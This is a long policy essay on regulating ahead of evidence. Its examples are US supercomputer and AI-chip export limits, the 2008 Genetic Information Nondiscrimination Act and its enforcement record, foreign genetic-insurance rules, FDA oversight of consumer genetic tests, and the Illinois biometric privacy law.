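Controls would have no purpose without the first two premises and could not work without the third. Goodman and colleagues used the premises to calculate a range for the limit. The bottom of the range was the speed of the fastest machine that governments could no longer control. The top was the speed needed for the least demanding military task that such a machine could not do. In mid-1995 they put the bottom at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Above that, they found one group of military research tasks starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another of operational tasks, such as detailed weather forecasting, at about 10,000.

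They judged whether a machine was controllable by six features:

- Size: small machines are easier to move, and need no special rooms or cooling.
- Age: owners replace machines after a few years, and manufacturers lose track of the old ones.
- Scalability: if owners can add processors themselves, a slow machine sold without a licence can become a fast one.
- Number in use: a company can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands.
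- Dealers: when a manufacturer sells through other firms, no single company follows the machine to its final user.
- Price of the basic version: a cheaper starting model has many more potential buyers.

The third feature mattered most for the machines they were worried about. In March 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor computer for $128,000 and an 18-processor version for $1.2 million. The owner of a small configuration could enlarge it by plugging in more processor boards. The company was confident it knew where nearly all its machines were, but it could not know how many processors each one contained.

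Goodman and colleagues assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its first sale, when its successor arrived and a second-hand market developed. Their forecast for 1997 therefore mostly concerned machines that manufacturers were already introducing in 1995. They predicted that the limit of control would rise to about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. They also urged the government to review the limit every year, because projections in this industry were seldom reliable for more than a year.

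The government set the civilian limit at 7,000 in January 1996, the highest figure the study's analysis supported. It did not change the limit until July 1999, about two years after the study's forecast date for it to become unenforceable.

### What the auditors found in 1998

GAO reported that the study had no empirical evidence or analysis to support its conclusion that these machines were uncontrollable. Goodman and colleagues had said that the cost of tracking the machines was no longer tolerable, but had not estimated it. They gave only loose figures for the six features. For example, they put the number of machines that would be too many to track at anywhere from 200 to several thousand. The study also left out an assessment the government had asked for, of how well particular countries could use fast computers for military purposes.

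Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 when, according to their main source, exports of computers below 4,000 could not be controlled. The Defense Department had also not carried out a threat assessment, because nobody had asked it to.

The study's principal author answered the last criticism by telling the auditors that the government did not systematically collect the data needed for such an assessment. Goodman and colleagues had said much the same in 1995. They had about three months for the project, described their data on military uses as inadequate, and asked the government to gather better information. They did gather considerable evidence on processor speeds, sales channels and the ease of upgrading. GAO's criticism is strongest against the study's step from this evidence to calling machines "uncontrollable", because the study had no figures on how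 many had been diverted.

Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) gave some support to both sides in a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before, because few military uses still clearly satisfied all three premises. According to GAO, they also noted a proposal to rate each machine at the highest speed it could reach, whatever its configuration when sold, so that buyers could no longer avoid the limit by adding processors later. The machines had therefore been uncontrollable partly because of how officials rated them, and officials could change that.

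Export figures do not show whether the 1997 forecast was right. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies exported 3,967 machines rated at 2,000 MTOPS or more, of which only 329 exceeded 7,000. GAO found that countries such as China and Russia could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. Agencies had no evidence that such countries had secretly upgraded American machines beyond the limits, though an owner could do this without the manufacturer's knowledge. Desktop computers did not reach 7,000 MTOPS until several years after 1997. In the U.S. Senate's *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), Harold Johnson, who presented the audit, cautioned that GAO had examined how officials reached their decision and had not tried to determine the right limit.

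After the limits rose, the number of export licences the government approved for fast computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, while exports grew from about 300 machines to more than 3,300. GAO warned that causes other than the higher limits may have contributed. Even under the stricter rule, officials refused only one application in 1995, although exporters withdrew another 63. From January 1996 to September 1997, China bought 77 machines, none of which needed an individual licence.

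The 1996 rule also made exporters responsible for deciding whether a customer was civilian or military. American companies often lacked the information to do this, especially in China. In the best-known failure, IBM computers (17 by GAO's count, 16 by McLoughlin and Fergusson's) reached Arzamas-16, the Russian laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. The sale was illegal under the new rule too, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the computers to a civilian centre that opened in the same town in October 1999.

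Congress had already responded by tightening the law. From early 1998 exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China or Russia, and officials had ten days to object. Officials also had to visit each machine after the sale to check that it was where it should be. These visits confirmed where a computer was but seldom how it was used. By January 2002 about 700 checks in China were outstanding, though some were for machines no longer fast enough to fall under the controls.

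The same law made the limit harder to correct. The president had to justify each increase in the notification level to Congress and then wait six months. At one doubling every 15 months, the limit would have needed to rise by another third during the wait. The law also specified MTOPS as the measure, so officials could not simply switch to a better one. When President Clinton raised the limit in January 2001, he said he favoured ending the controls, but the statute required him to keep them.

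### The Itanium forecast

The next increase began in August 2001, when the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of American computer companies and trade associations, wrote to the government asking it to raise the limit from 85,000 MTOPS. The coalition based its argument on Intel's new Itanium processor. A server (a computer that manages data for a network) with 32 Itaniums would rate about 190,000 MTOPS, and the coalition expected such servers to be common very soon.

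Defense officials told GAO that industry representatives had predicted that 32-processor Itanium servers would flood the market in early 2002. The representatives had also said that China was the market that mattered in the long term, and that foreign competitors would capture it if the limit was not raised. In a report to Congress dated December 28, 2001, the administration repeated the prediction about the servers and named ten companies in the United States, Europe and Japan as their makers. President Bush announced the new limit of 190,000 a few days later, and it took effect in March.

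The auditors then contacted all ten companies. *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (GAO 2002) reported that as of May only Unisys was making a 32-processor Itanium server. Unisys's head of government affairs was one of the coalition's two chairmen. Some of the other companies planned to introduce such a server in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to, because there was little software for such powerful machines and little demand. A market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter of 2002.

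The Commerce Department could have checked the forecast through a formal study, provided for in export regulations, of whether foreign suppliers sold an equivalent product. Officials said they had not done one because industry had made its case informally, and senior officials also said the department lacked the resources. The department had looked at the manufacturers' websites, where GAO found little to support the claim. The department's own records showed a small market. In 2001 it received 16 licence applications for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, six of them for sales to China. Japan, the other main exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year.

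The law also required the administration to assess what militaries could do with the computers newly released from export limits, but the administration had barely tried. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs. The officials who prepared the report said they had chosen 190,000 MTOPS based on the market and what they thought they could control.

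In its reply to GAO, the Commerce Department conceded that the market might have developed more slowly than expected. The State Department accepted several of the criticisms but defended the decision, arguing that anyone who could not import a fast computer could link slower ones together, so control was futile whether or not the Itanium servers existed. Two American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, were moving to networks of ordinary workstations. The State Department said that most weapons calculations would run on uncontrolled machines, although they might take slightly longer.

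By contrast, an October 2001 Defense Department analysis had concluded that linked computers did not match a purpose-built machine and should not justify lifting all the controls. Officials in the department were divided on this. GAO said that linked systems were slower and harder to run, and that the new limit meant other countries did not have to build them. But in December 2000 GAO had called the control system ineffective because it could not stop countries from linking uncontrolled computers.

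The Itanium forecast was wrong about both the date and the number of manufacturers, but that does not show that raising the limit was a mistake. If linked computers could already do nearly everything a 190,000-MTOPS server could, the higher limit gave foreign buyers little new capability and spared American exporters some pointless license applications. The administration, however, had not made this argument in its report to Congress. It had said only that a later review would consider linked computers, so legislators had no chance to weigh the better reason before the limit changed.

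### How clusters broke the measure

A cluster is a group of separate computers that share a calculation over a network. Exporters rated each computer on its own, so nobody needed a licence for the individual computers. Eighteen of the 1998 personal computers rated at 408 MTOPS had a combined rating of about 7,350 MTOPS, above the civilian limit at the time.

The share of that combined speed a user could obtain depended on the task. Key searches suit a cluster perfectly. In a weather forecast, by contrast, each machine might calculate one patch of the atmosphere and need its neighbours' results before taking the next step, so a slow network holds up the whole calculation. In 1995 ordinary networks were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a purpose-built parallel machine. Goodman and colleagues reported that clusters did well at image analysis and poorly at weather prediction,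 and they left clusters out of their estimate of what was uncontrollable. They also warned that the technology was changing quickly and needed a separate study.

Events soon supported the State Department's view. In 2003 Virginia Tech, an American university, built the third-fastest computer in the world on the standard ranking by linking 1,100 Apple desktop computers, for about $5 million. Some calculations still ran better on specialised machines, but an export limit on individual computers no longer stopped a determined buyer from building a supercomputer.

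Export controls had also encouraged other countries to build their own machines. Indian engineers, tired of the price of American supercomputers and the conditions attached to them, introduced the Param 8600 in 1992, which they had built from commercially available processors without needing a supercomputer export licence. By 1995 India had installed more than 30 Param systems at home and abroad, including in Russia. They were far less powerful than the best American machines, and as late as 1998 American officials believed that the series rated only about 2,000 MTOPS.

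MTOPS had other weaknesses as a proxy for military usefulness. The rating did not reflect a computer's memory size, how quickly it exchanged data with other devices, or whether it could survive in a vehicle. Two machines with equal ratings could perform very differently on the same program. Between December 2000 and April 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board (a panel that advises the Pentagon) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, all recommended abandoning the measure. They did not agree on a replacement, and the think tank argued that no single number would be adequate.

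In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted a new measure, adjusted peak performance, and the United States followed in April 2006. The measure counts only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, the kind most scientific simulations use, in trillions of operations a second (teraflops). It then multiplies the speed by 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised type in many traditional supercomputers, and by 0.3 for others. The initial limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a machine made of ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 trillion operations a second, roughly a hundred times the speed of a good desktop computer of the time.

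The change removed ordinary machines from the rule and gave less weight to processors anyone could buy. It did nothing to stop people from assembling clusters, and the new limit was still fixed while the industry kept growing. Governments have raised it several times since.

### The same problems with AI chips

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, began restricting sales to China of the chips used to train and run AI models. The rule covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them, supercomputers and chip-making equipment, among other things (BIS, 2023). BIS said it aimed to hold back China's surveillance and military modernisation, including its development of advanced weapons.

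This time officials did take account of the connections between chips. AI developers train large models on thousands of linked chips, so the rule applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with others. A chip counted as fast if its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, came to 4,800 or more. Its connections had to carry 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then a standard AI chip, scored 4,992 and had connections of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed an export licence.

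Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had slower connections to other chips, at 400 gigabytes a second. It later offered a similarly modified version of the A100's successor. The slower connections made training large models somewhat less efficient, but the chips remained very useful and legal to sell.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection test, so that any chip rated 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also added a test of performance density, the chip's rating divided by its area in square millimetres. Without this second test, a manufacturer could have split a large chip into smaller ones, each below the limit, and sold them for the buyer to link together. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 6.0. If it were split in two, each half would rate only 2,496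 but would have the same density. The new rule covered chips rated as low as 1,600 if their density was at least 5.92, so both halves would need a licence.

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, for the new limits. A lower tier of the rule began at a rating of 2,400 for chips of moderate density, and the H20 rated about 2,370. It was slow for training but had a large, fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. Goodman and colleagues had criticised MTOPS for ignoring memory, among other features. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, and three months later said it would grant the licences. In January 2026 BIS began considering applications for China case by case for chips rated below 21,000, and added a limit on memory speed.

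Consumer products have already exceeded the 4,800 limit. Nvidia's best graphics card for video games was rated at about 2,300 in 2020, and its 2022 successor, the RTX 4090, at about 5,300. The 2022 rule did not cover the RTX 4090 because the card lacked fast connections, but the 2023 rule did. Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers, rated at about 4,700.

Laptops are further from the limit. In 2024 Microsoft required computers in its Copilot+ range to have an AI processor capable of 40 trillion operations a second, which at 8 bits gives a rating of 320. The 4,800 limit is 15 times that, or just under four doublings away. If these processors double in speed every two years, ordinary laptops will reach the limit in about 2032.

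## Did banning genetic discrimination before it was common work?

Export officials had to keep revising the limits on computers because they had written a speed into the rule. The *Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008*, or GINA, which the US Congress passed, had no numerical limit that advances in technology could make obsolete. It depended on a hazard forecast about how people would behave. Congress expected that once genetic tests became cheap and informative, insurers and employers would use them to turn away healthy people who might fall ill later.

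Genetic tests did become numerous and cheap. About 300 existed in the mid-1990s, when Representative Louise Slaughter introduced the first bill, and more than 1,200 existed by 2008. Sequencing a whole human genome cost roughly a million dollars in 2008 and costs less than a thousand now. It is much less clear that, without the ban, insurers and employers would have discriminated as Congress feared.

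### What GINA forbids

GINA defines genetic information broadly, to include a person's own genetic tests, the tests of relatives as distant as a first cousin's child, and any disease those relatives have had. An employer can therefore break the law by asking about family illnesses on a questionnaire.

A health insurer may not use this information to decide whom to cover or what to charge. It also may not require a genetic test, or buy genetic information about people before they enrol. It may raise an employer's premium when a worker becomes ill, but it may not raise it further because the worker's relatives in the same plan might carry the same risk. Officials can fine an insurer $100 a day for each person affected.

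An employer may not use genetic information in hiring, firing, pay or promotion, and usually may not ask for it or buy it. Exceptions include managers learning a family history by accident, voluntary wellness programmes, and monitoring workers exposed to toxic substances.

GINA leaves large gaps. *Medical genetics and genomic medicine in the United States of America* lists life, disability and long-term-care insurance as exclusions, along with several military and federal health schemes. Employers with fewer than 15 workers are also exempt. GINA protects people only against discrimination based on judgments about their future health, so once a disease has appeared, they have to rely on disability law.

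GINA does not let workers sue over a neutral policy that happens to hurt people with certain genes more than others. Congress put off deciding whether to allow such suits until the science was clearer, and the statute scheduled a commission for 2014 to review developments in genetics and advise on the question.

### A law with few cases behind it

The statute's opening findings cite forced sterilisation laws, beginning with Indiana's in 1907, and the compulsory screening of Black Americans for sickle cell anaemia in the 1970s. They name only one recent workplace case. They also give a second purpose for the law, to calm public fear so that people would take genetic tests and take part in research.

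Jessica Roberts (2010), in *Preempting Discrimination*, described GINA as perhaps the first American anti-discrimination law to come before the discrimination. Earlier laws on race, age and disability answered long histories of exclusion. For genetic information, Roberts found three federal cases:

- Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California allegedly tested the blood and urine of new employees for sickle cell, syphilis and pregnancy without their knowledge. It settled for $2.2 million after an appeals court revived part of the workers' suit in 1998. This is the case in the findings.
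- The Burlington Northern Santa Fe railway secretly tested employees who said their work had given them carpal tunnel syndrome, a nerve disorder of the wrist. It was looking for a genetic predisposition. The railway denied breaking the law but also settled for $2.2 million, in 2002.
- Terri Sergeant, a manager at an insurance company, lost her job after a diagnosis of a genetic lung disorder. Federal investigators supported her complaint.

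All three made at least some headway under older laws, and opponents of the bill cited this as a reason to reject it. Burton Fishman, a lawyer who testified against the bill, called it "a remedy in search of a problem". He pointed out that more than thirty states already banned genetic discrimination at work and that none had a reported case. Supporters largely accepted the facts but drew the opposite conclusion. Slaughter argued that Congress should not wait until hundreds or thousands of people had suffered.

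There was some weaker evidence that the threat was real. In one survey, genetic counsellors and family doctors knew of 582 people who had been refused a job or insurance because of a predisposition, a number its authors considered modest. In a 2008 Georgetown University study, insurers made 92 decisions about hypothetical applicants. In seven, they would have refused cover, charged more or excluded a condition because of a genetic test. But many of the people who wrote to a federal advisory committee about discrimination described problems GINA would not have solved, such as a dental insurer refusing to pay for a child's dentures.

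The evidence that people feared discrimination was stronger. More than 90 percent of Americans told pollsters they worried that someone could use their genetic test results against them. A senator cited a study in which a third of women offered a test for breast cancer risk declined because of possible discrimination. Roberts cautioned that people may give discrimination as their reason when they don't want to know their results or dread telling their families.

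After 13 years of failed bills, the House passed GINA by 414 votes to 1 and the Senate passed it unanimously. Four months later, Congress widened the definition of disability, reversing court decisions that GINA's supporters had cited as a reason for a separate genetics law. Roberts thought this change could have weakened the case for GINA if the debate had lasted a few months longer.

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) would not have removed the need for the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA). In *Darby v. Childvine* (2020), a federal appeals court said that a mutation that merely predisposes someone to cancer is not itself a disability under the ADA. The worker's suit went ahead only because she had also alleged abnormal cell growth. A healthy person with the same mutation would have to rely on GINA.

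### What Roberts expected

Roberts saw a good case for acting early. The law would impose little burden, since insurers and employers had no established practice to give up and there was no backlog of victims waiting to sue. It could also prevent a stigma from forming, because so few people had taken a genetic test that the "genetically disadvantaged" were not yet a recognised group.

Roberts had doubts about enforcement and proof. Under the US Constitution, Congress can generally let people sue state governments for damages over discrimination only if it has identified a pattern of unconstitutional conduct by states. If Congress passes a law before the discrimination exists, it has no such pattern to identify, so she expected that state employees might be unable to claim damages.

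She also predicted that if discrimination stayed rare, nobody would know whether GINA had worked or had never been needed, the same problem as with the low number of nuclear states. Some research suggested that people would trust GINA only after someone had used it in court, but if employers obeyed it, there would be few cases to bring. Passing the law might even have made people more afraid by suggesting that the danger was serious.

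### The record since 2009

Workers who want to sue under GINA must first file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The EEOC received 201 GINA charges in fiscal year 2010, the first year of enforcement, against 25,165 for disability. The number rose to 245 in 2011 and 280 in 2012. EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021) covers the five years to 2020:

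| Fiscal year | GINA charges | Share of all charges | Money recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 238 | 0.26% | $0.8 million |
| 2017 | 206 | 0.24% | $0.7 million |
| 2018 | 220 | 0.29% | $0.4 million |
| 2019 | 209 | 0.29% | $0.4 million |
| 2020 | 440 | 0.65% | $0.5 million |

The agency closed 1,350 GINA charges in those years, and about 19 percent ended in a settlement or another result that favoured the worker or supported the complaint. These figures overstate GINA's role because they include charges that combined a GINA claim with other claims. The pandemic may explain the jump in 2020, because an employer who asked whether a worker's relatives had COVID-19 was asking for family medical history.

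Few charges became lawsuits. Bloomberg Law's *Genetic Bias Law Has Worked Perfectly, or Maybe Not at All* (2020) found that the EEOC had filed only 12 GINA cases, none of them since 2017. Legal scholars told the publication that no worker had yet won a suit accusing an employer of using genetic information to discriminate. The agency has filed a few more cases since. Two of its 111 lawsuits in fiscal 2024 included a GINA claim, but it brought no GINA claims in the first half of fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq.

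The EEOC's cases have mostly been about questionnaires. Its first, in 2013, was against Fabricut, an Oklahoma fabric distributor whose medical examiner had asked a job applicant about diseases in her family. The company paid $50,000 to settle that claim and a disability claim. In 2023 the retailer Dollar General paid $1 million over similar questions to warehouse applicants in Alabama.

The best-known GINA verdict arose from a workplace misconduct investigation. Someone was repeatedly defecating in a Georgia grocery warehouse run by Atlas Logistics, and the company asked two workers for cheek swabs to compare their DNA with the feces. Neither matched, and both men sued. In *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics* (2015), a federal judge ruled that the company had broken GINA's ban on requesting genetic information, even though the test revealed nothing about anyone's health. A jury awarded the men about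 $2.2 million, which a legal cap reduced to $600,000.

Nobody who spoke in the debates had foreseen such a case, but the law proved useful because its drafters had banned employers from asking for genetic information as well as from discriminating on it. Areheart and Roberts later argued in *GINA, Big Data, and the Future of Employee Privacy* that GINA's main value is as a privacy law for workers, though they conceded that it may not have calmed fears of medical testing. Courts have not always read the law as broadly as the Georgia judge did. In *Punt v. Kelly Services* (2017), one of the few cases to reach a federal appeals court, a worker with breast cancer lost because she could not show that her employer had acted on genetic information.

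### Did people stop being afraid?

A law against genetic discrimination can reassure people only if they know it exists. In 2010, health departments in Connecticut, Michigan, Ohio and Oregon added questions about genetic discrimination to a telephone survey. Fewer than 20 percent of adults knew of any law against it. More than 80 percent thought it important for such laws to address life insurance, which GINA does not cover.

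Fear also persisted among people who had the law explained to them. In the MedSeq Project, a Harvard-led trial of whole-genome sequencing in ordinary medical care, some patients who declined to take part cited worries about insurance. Researchers running such trials have to tell volunteers that GINA does not cover life, disability or long-term-care insurance, so an accurate explanation can confirm the fear. Testing has still grown enormously, but prices fell so far that it is hard to tell from this growth how much GINA helped.

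### Why are there so few cases?

One explanation is that GINA deterred employers. This is fairly convincing for family medical histories. Many employers used to collect them on standard medical forms, and the settlements gave the rest a reason to delete the questions. The evidence is thin for genetic tests, because hardly any employers used them before 2008. The lack of earlier lawsuits is only limited evidence that the practice was rare, though, because victims had little legal basis to sue where no law clearly banned it, and rejected applicants seldom learn the reason.

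The second explanation is that the feared discrimination never came. Employers had some motive to discriminate, since more than half of insured Americans are in health plans their employers fund directly. One woman told the federal advisory committee that after she had preventive surgery, her boss offered to pay her to switch to her husband's insurance. But employers have better ways to save money, because most genetic tests give only a rough probability of an illness that may be decades away, by which time the worker will probably have left.

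Health insurers had a stronger motive, as the Georgetown study suggests, but from 2014 the Affordable Care Act barred them from refusing customers or charging them more because of their health. That removed their reason to use genetic tests that predict diseases such as cancer. GINA's insurance rules had applied for only about five years by then, and they would matter again if Congress repealed the Affordable Care Act.

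The third possibility is that GINA doesn't cover the settings where people are most exposed to genetic discrimination. Life and disability insurers, which it leaves out, set prices by individual risk and keep customers for decades. In most states they may lawfully ask about genetic tests, though Florida banned this in 2020. GINA doesn't cover schools either. In Palo Alto, California, school officials told an 11-year-old boy to transfer because he carried genetic markers for cystic fibrosis, although he did not have the disease. His parents sued under disability law, and the University of Utah's *Genetic Discrimination* uses their case to argue that GINA should cover more.

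The third explanation fits insurance best, and the second fits employers' use of genetic tests. Deterrence probably explains the decline of family-history questions, which were already common when Congress passed GINA in 2008. If this is right, GINA had a much larger visible effect on that existing practice than on the practices its sponsors had forecast.

### Other countries started with life insurance

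In countries where the state pays for most health care, the argument has mainly been about life insurance. Insurers there worry about adverse selection, where people who know they are at high risk buy more cover.

Suppose 1,000 people each buy $100,000 of cover for a period in which one percent of them will die. Claims will come to about $1 million, so the insurer must charge each customer $1,000 to break even. Ten more people then learn from a test that their risk is 20 percent, keep the result private and buy $500,000 of cover each. Their expected claims add another $1 million, and the insurer must now charge everyone about $1,900 per $100,000. Some low-risk customers will leave at that price, and their departure will raise the price again. If the ten could buy only $100,000 each without disclosing their results, the price would be about $1,190. Real high-risk groups are usually much smaller,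 but the example shows why several countries have protected people only up to a certain amount of cover.

Britain limits insurers' use of genetic tests by agreement with the industry. Insurers accepted a moratorium in 2001, and in 2018 the government and the Association of British Insurers replaced it with a code that is still in force and has no end date. Under the code, insurers may not require or pressure anyone to take a predictive test. They may ask for an existing predictive result only for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, and only when the customer wants more than £500,000 of life cover. The code is easy to correct because the government and the association can revise the list of tests without legislation, but it depends on the industry's continued consent.

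Canada's *Genetic Non-Discrimination Act* of 2017 goes much further. *Epigenetic Discrimination* reports that the Act bars everyone except health care practitioners and researchers from requiring a genetic test, or disclosure of a result, as a condition of a contract for goods or services. The ban covers life insurance of any amount. Offenders risk a fine of up to C$1 million or five years in prison. Quebec challenged the Act as an intrusion on provincial powers, but the Supreme Court upheld it five to four in 2020, and it remains in force.

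In the Canadian debate, actuaries warned of steep rises in premiums, while two economists writing for the federal privacy commissioner expected little effect. Premiums also depend on interest rates and general mortality, so comparing them before and after 2017 would not show who was right.

Australia began with self-regulation. Under an industry moratorium that started in July 2019, life insurers agreed not to ask for genetic results on policies up to A$500,000. Monash University researchers who monitored the moratorium concluded that it was inadequate and recommended legislation. The government announced a full ban in September 2024 and introduced a bill in November 2025. The moratorium stayed in place while Parliament considered the bill. Australian legislators therefore had several years of evidence about how a weaker rule worked, which the US Congress did not have in 2008.

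### Polygenic scores and consumer tests

The tests that Congress discussed mostly looked for a single powerful mutation, such as those in the BRCA1 gene that greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. Common illnesses such as heart disease usually reflect thousands of variants with tiny effects. A polygenic score adds them up:

S = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here x is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and β is the weight researchers have estimated for that variant from large studies. Two copies of a variant weighted 0.2 and one copy of a variant weighted 0.1 add 0.5 to a person's score. A doctor then compares the total with other people's. The weights come largely from studies of people of European ancestry, so the scores work less well for everyone else.

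Park, Baruch and Cohen (2026), in *Polygenic disease risk scoring and genetic non-discrimination*, argue that GINA clearly covers a score made only from genetic tests and family history. They think it should also cover a score that includes other data, such as age or a protein measurement, though the statute does not address such scores. *Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications of Gene‐Environment Interaction Research* calls it unclear whether GINA covers polygenic scores at all. Park, Baruch and Cohen's reading fits the statute's wording better, since the calculation begins with an analysis of DNA, but no court has to accept it for scores that include other data.

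Park and colleagues find a more serious gap in the legal protection of workers with high scores. They imagine a healthy 30-year-old construction worker whose score shows a high risk of heart disease and who asks for less stressful duties. GINA would bar his employer from firing him over the score, but neither GINA nor disability law would require the employer to change his duties. They also imagine a chemical factory worker who has a high score for a lung disease and is already slightly breathless. A court might decide that the disease has appeared, in which case GINA would no longer protect him from discrimination based on it. Disability law would not protect him either, because his symptoms are too mild to count as a disability. As doctors learn to diagnose diseases earlier, more people could fall into this gap.

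Congress pictured genetic results in medical files, but consumer testing has put many of them in the hands of private companies. By 2025, 23andMe alone had about 15 million customers. When it filed for bankruptcy that March, their data went up for sale, and a non-profit led by its co-founder bought the business for $305 million. GINA would have stopped a health insurer or employer from using the data against those customers, but it has no rules on who may own a genetic database. Some employers now offer workers genomic tests as a benefit. The exception for voluntary wellness programmes allows this as long as the employer receives only group results.

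### Regulating whether the tests work

Congress was trying to prevent the misuse of accurate genetic test results, but results could also be inaccurate. In November 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered 23andMe to stop selling health reports on more than 250 diseases and conditions because the company had not shown that the reports were reliable. The FDA was particularly worried that a false BRCA result could lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery or to skip screening she needed.

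When a mutation is rare, many of the positive results from even a very accurate test can be false. Suppose one woman in 400 carries a dangerous BRCA mutation, and a test finds every carrier but wrongly flags one in 1,000 non-carriers. Among 400,000 women, it will identify 1,000 carriers and wrongly flag 399 non-carriers, so about 29 percent of the positive results will be false.

This rule addressed a present harm, and the FDA could ask for evidence, which 23andMe supplied one report at a time. In 2015 the FDA authorised a carrier test for Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, and in 2017 it authorised reports on the risk of ten diseases, including Parkinson's and late-onset Alzheimer's. In 2018 it allowed a report on the three BRCA mutations most common in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent, with a warning that more than 1,000 others were known. In 2023 it cleared an expanded version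 covering 41 more. Customers waited years for some information, but the delay ended when the company produced the data.

The FDA had less success with tests that laboratories design and run themselves. It had long claimed authority over them but mostly did not use it, because it viewed them as simple tests that a hospital made for its own patients. By the 2020s, large companies were selling complex genetic tests nationwide under the same exemption. In May 2024, the FDA issued a rule to phase out the exemption over four years. Laboratories sued, and on March 31, 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule, holding that such tests are professional services and not medical devices. The FDA did not appeal and withdrew the rule that September. The agency had waited for evidence that the exemption no longer suited the technology, and by the time it acted, an established industry was ready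 to challenge the change in court.

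## Did early biometric privacy laws foresee how the technology would be used?

Illinois passed a law on biometric data less than five months after GINA became law. Its legislators were worried about fingerprint payments at supermarket checkouts, but the people who later sued under the law mostly complained about face recognition in photo albums and fingerprint readers on workplace time clocks.

A biometric identifier is a measurement of the body that can be used to tell one person from another, such as a fingerprint, a voice or the proportions of a face. Software converts the measurement into a list of numbers called a template and scores how similar two templates are. The operator picks a cut-off score, and any pair above it counts as a match. A higher cut-off gives fewer false matches, but the system more often fails to recognise the right person.

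Verification compares one person with one stored template, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification compares an unknown person with many templates, and the expected number of wrong matches grows with each comparison. If a system wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a thief has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking a stolen phone. Police who use the same system to search ten million driving-licence photos can expect about ten wrong matches per search. A street camera that checks 100,000 passers-by against a watch list of 1,000 people makes 100 million comparisons and raises about 100 false alarms. Verification also usually needs the person's cooperation, whereas a camera can identify people who don't know it is there.

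### A law for fingerprint payments

Pay By Touch, a San Francisco company, let shoppers pay by pressing a finger on a scanner. According to the law firm Drinker Biddle (2017), investors put $340 million into it and millions of consumers signed up, but it went bankrupt and stopped operating in March 2008.

Two months later Representative Kathy Ryg presented a biometric privacy bill. The Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2008) records her explaining that thousands of customers of Jewel-Osco, Shell and other chains were wondering what would happen to their fingerprints and financial details. A bankruptcy court had just approved the sale of the company's database. Ryg knew of no opposition, nobody asked a question, and the House passed the bill 113 to 0.

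The findings at the start of the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* contain a hazard forecast. People can replace a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint, so anyone whose biometric data leaked would face a higher risk of identity theft with no remedy. The Act therefore gave private companies several duties:

- Before collecting an identifier, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release.
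- It must publish a schedule for destroying the data, at the latest three years after its last contact with the person.
- It may not sell the data, and may disclose it only with consent or for a few listed reasons.

Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation could sue for $1,000 if the company had been negligent, or $5,000 if it had acted recklessly or on purpose, plus legal fees. People with larger actual losses could claim those instead. *SB 2400* (2008), a notice by the civil liberties group ACLU of Illinois about the new law, called the penalties for negligence "minimal".

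The drafters considered uses beyond checkouts. An earlier version of the Illinois bill gave "facial recognition" as an example and covered any permanent physical characteristic that could place someone at a particular spot at a particular time. The final Act replaced this with a fixed list of retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. The earlier wording would have covered software that recognises people by their walk, which the final list omits. The Act also mentions releases that employees sign as a condition of employment, so the drafters knew that employers might collect fingerprints. Between the two versions, legislators added a finding that the technology's "full ramifications" were not fully known.

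They also removed government agencies from the bill and assigned the subject to a study committee. The committee's report was due before January 1, 2009, and all 27 members had to be in place four months earlier, by about the start of September 2008. The Act took effect on October 3, about a month after the deadline for filling the committee.

### Photo tagging and time clocks

Hardly anyone used the law for about seven years. Then, in 2015, Illinois users sued Facebook over Tag Suggestions, a feature that scanned the faces in uploaded photos and proposed names for them. Facebook argued that the law excluded photographs. The judge ruled that the law covered face templates that software made from them, and Facebook eventually settled for $650 million. About 1.6 million people received roughly $400 each. Google later paid $100 million over a similar feature in Google Photos, according to Capitol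 Fax's *It's just a bill* (2024).

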